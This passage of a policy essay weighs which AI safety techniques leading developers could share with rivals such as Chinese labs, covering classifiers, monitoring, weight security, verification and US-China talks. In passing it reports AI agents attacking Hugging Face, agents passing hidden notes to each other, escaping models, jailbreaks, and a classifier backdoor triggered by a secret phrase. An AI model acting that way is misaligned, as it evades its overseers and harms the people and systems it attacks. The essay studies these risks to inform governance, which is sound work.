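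The leaders have already published their frameworks, so sharing them reveals nothing new. Incident reports are nearly as easy to share, as long as they leave out security flaws that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI's account of agents leaving notes for each other in an internal service, for example, gives other developers a reason to check their own services. Western developers and officials could also learn from China. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to design such a system.

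Evaluation methods are easy to share only when they measure fairly harmless skills. A test for biased answers reveals no secrets, but a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may reveal what the testers know about weapons. RAND also warns that a developer could use a test of cyberattack skills to train a model in those skills. Some of the techniques that testers use to get the best out of a model also improve the product. One example, from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues' *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), is telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and is now in some reasoning models' standing instructions.

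Z.ai already runs one of the tests that Anthropic uses to judge how dangerous a model is. It could also benefit from a rule for which score should delay a release, which a leader could share without revealing anything dangerous.

A misuse classifier is harder to share because it needs examples of what to block, and a good set of examples for biological weapons would show an attacker which questions matter. Sharing the method is safer. In 2025 Anthropic published a way of training classifiers on examples that another model writes from a list of rules. In its tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while the computing power needed to run the model rose by about 24%. A rival could use the same method with its own rules.

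Classifiers can also block legitimate users, and a rival that copied the leaders' filters would have the same problem. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards stopped them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive described this to the UN Security Council in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

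Alignment training could make a rival's models both much safer and much more capable. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It can make a model refuse to help a criminal, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, which customers will pay for. RAND adds that the method can instill any values, including Chinese Communist Party ideology.

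A rival that monitored its internal use of AI models could catch an escaping model within minutes instead of weeks. But to demonstrate its monitors properly, OpenAI would have to show the rival real records of its models' written reasoning, and the rival could train its own model on them. OpenAI has described its monitors publicly, but it could hardly send engineers to set them up at DeepSeek.

Better security for model weights wouldn't make a rival's model more capable. But each side would have to discuss its weak points with the people most likely to exploit them. A government that spies on its rival's laboratories might also prefer those laboratories to stay badly guarded.

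### What researchers recommend

RAND advised against technical cooperation with China and recommended concentrating on risk management rules, incident reporting and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. It worried that even research with a clear safety purpose could help a competitor. For example, interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These are especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

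Bucknall and colleagues are more open to technical cooperation. They ask whether it would advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by planting a back door. They conclude that shared protocols and verification research carry the least risk. They consider evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters, harder cases but don't rule them out.

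Verification means checking a claim while learning as little else as possible. One country might confirm how much computing power another used in a training run without seeing the model. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification wouldn't by itself make a follower's model safer, but it could help with promises like Anthropic's, which depend on what other developers do.

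Misuse classifiers and the security of weights are useful tests of the four criteria, because both are hard to share.

| Would sharing it... | Misuse classifiers | Security of weights |
|---|---|---|
| advance dangerous capabilities? | Hardly | No |
| help a rival to catch up? | Slightly, by making releases easier | No |
| expose secrets? | Yes, if it includes detailed examples | Yes, if engineers discuss real defences |
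| let somebody do harm? | Yes, if the rival learns how to beat the leader's own filter | Yes, if somebody maps the defences or plants a back door |

With either technique, a leader that hands over its finished system risks revealing secrets and enabling harm. Sharing only a method or a standard is much safer. Bucknall and colleagues list common standards for securing weights among the low-risk protocols. Rivals could agree on how security chips should work, or on how an outsider could check a company's precautions without seeing its weights, and then each build their own version. The form in which a leader shares a technique can therefore matter more than which technique it shares.

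The criteria measure only risk, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave the benefits to later work. This is a serious gap, because a document that reveals little may also be of little use to the recipient. A government that chose topics only for their low risk could hold years of meetings without making any models safer.

### Four objections

Sharing alignment methods that make models more useful could help a rival overtake the leader. A common counterargument is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND partly agrees, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to keep a new training method private, but leaders could still discuss RLHF, which Chinese developers have used for years.

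RAND also worries that a rival with safer AI, like one with safer warheads, could take more risks. Suppose a shared method halves the chance of failure in each place where a rival uses AI. If the rival then uses AI in three times as many places, total failures rise by half. The risk is most worrying for weapons, where a somewhat safer but still unreliable system could start a crisis. The argument is less convincing for chatbots and coding agents, because companies around the world already use Chinese models whether or not they are safe. Leaders could share methods for those products but not for military systems.

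Followers may also ignore what they are given. For example, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not publish safety frameworks even after a Shanghai laboratory had helped write one they could adopt. Sharing works better if someone, such as a regulator or a large customer, also insists on adoption. Leaders can help by choosing techniques that a follower only has to build into its model once.

Finally, recipients may suspect hidden flaws, as Pakistan did with American locks. Such fears can be reasonable. In 2006 the American standards agency, NIST, approved a method of generating random numbers for cryptography that turned out to have a possible back door, and documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency was responsible. But a few years earlier, NIST had chosen its main encryption standard through an open competition. Two Belgians designed the winner, researchers around the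 world tried to break it, and the US government came to trust it to protect its own secrets.

A trained classifier is much harder to inspect than an encryption method, because its billions of parameters could conceal that a secret phrase turns it off. A suspicious rival would do better to ask for the training method and train its own classifier, just as Soviet engineers could build their own nuclear weapon locks from an American explanation.

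### Who can talk to whom

Leading American companies can already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. These six companies include the four developers with the best grades from the Future of Life Institute but none of the five with the worst (Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral), so the forum has mostly connected the developers that needed the least help.

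Governments have a similar gap. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China. Its members have tested models together using British and Singaporean software. American officials have an obvious Chinese counterpart in the China AI Safety and Development Association. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, has warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, compiled the collection to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI. Statements like Yao's are encouraging, but they are easy to make.

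Informal contacts are stronger. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with researchers in any other foreign country. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Chinese and American experts have also kept meeting unofficially on subjects such as loss of control and biological risks. These ties are a promising start if Ding is right that such ties make it possible to share complex devices. But an American professor probably can't give a Chinese co-author access to a company's training systems.

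U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York in September 2026, and the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for such incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

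In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nearly all of these subjects are relatively easy to share with a rival.

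EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. This matters because a foreign government could mistake an escaped model for an attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry last summer, Beijing could reasonably have suspected American spies. The channel would have helped only if OpenAI had investigated much sooner than it did.

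The American side also has mixed motives. Bessent said in May that there would probably be no talks if China were ahead, and that he wanted to spread American best practices and values to the world (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials have argued that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to reveal less.

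### Export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed restricting or banning the export of 23 AI technologies. It describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government work. Under these rules, a Chinese developer that showed foreign engineers how it monitors such agents could be exporting a banned technology.

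AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Chinese developers could therefore still share a safety method in the easiest way, by publishing it, even if they needed permission to explain it privately to an American company. The exemption favours simple methods that others can use without help.

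American policy creates obstacles too. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips were already testing the friendlier relationship around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese developers may doubt that American companies want to help them while the American government is trying to slow them down. An American executive who helped DeepSeek secure its weights would also struggle to justify this to Congress.

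### Do AI companies share a reputation?

Nuclear operators help the weakest among them because one bad accident can turn the public against every reactor. An AI company has less reason to help a rival, since the rival's customers can respond to an accident by switching to the company's model.

Suppose a disaster at a follower would cost a leader $10 billion through stricter rules and lost public trust, but would also bring it $4 billion of new business. The leader would lose $6 billion overall, so helping the follower cut the chance of the disaster by one percentage point would be worth $60 million to the leader. If the new business were worth $9 billion, the same help would be worth only $10 million, and the leader might not bother.

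There are some signs that AI developers share a reputation. According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both asked the UN Security Council in September for systems to share warnings about incidents. Governments often write rules for the whole industry, so a leading developer has reason to fear a law passed after another developer's accident.

But leaders often treat followers' failures as a reason to distrust those companies. When Anthropic's researchers got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, they published the results, whereas nuclear reviewers share theirs only with other operators. Publication was useful to the many people who could already download the model. It also made a competitor look bad, and a company that expects this is unlikely to disclose its weaknesses voluntarily. Nationality makes the problem worse, because American customers may take a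 failure at DeepSeek as a warning about Chinese AI rather than about AI in general.

Leaders may have a better reason to help rivals when they could be victims themselves. Criminals who misuse a Chinese model can attack American companies, including AI developers. This gives Anthropic and OpenAI a selfish reason to explain their misuse filters to Z.ai, at least for the service Z.ai runs on its own servers. The United States had a similar interest in the Soviet Union having locks on its nuclear weapons.
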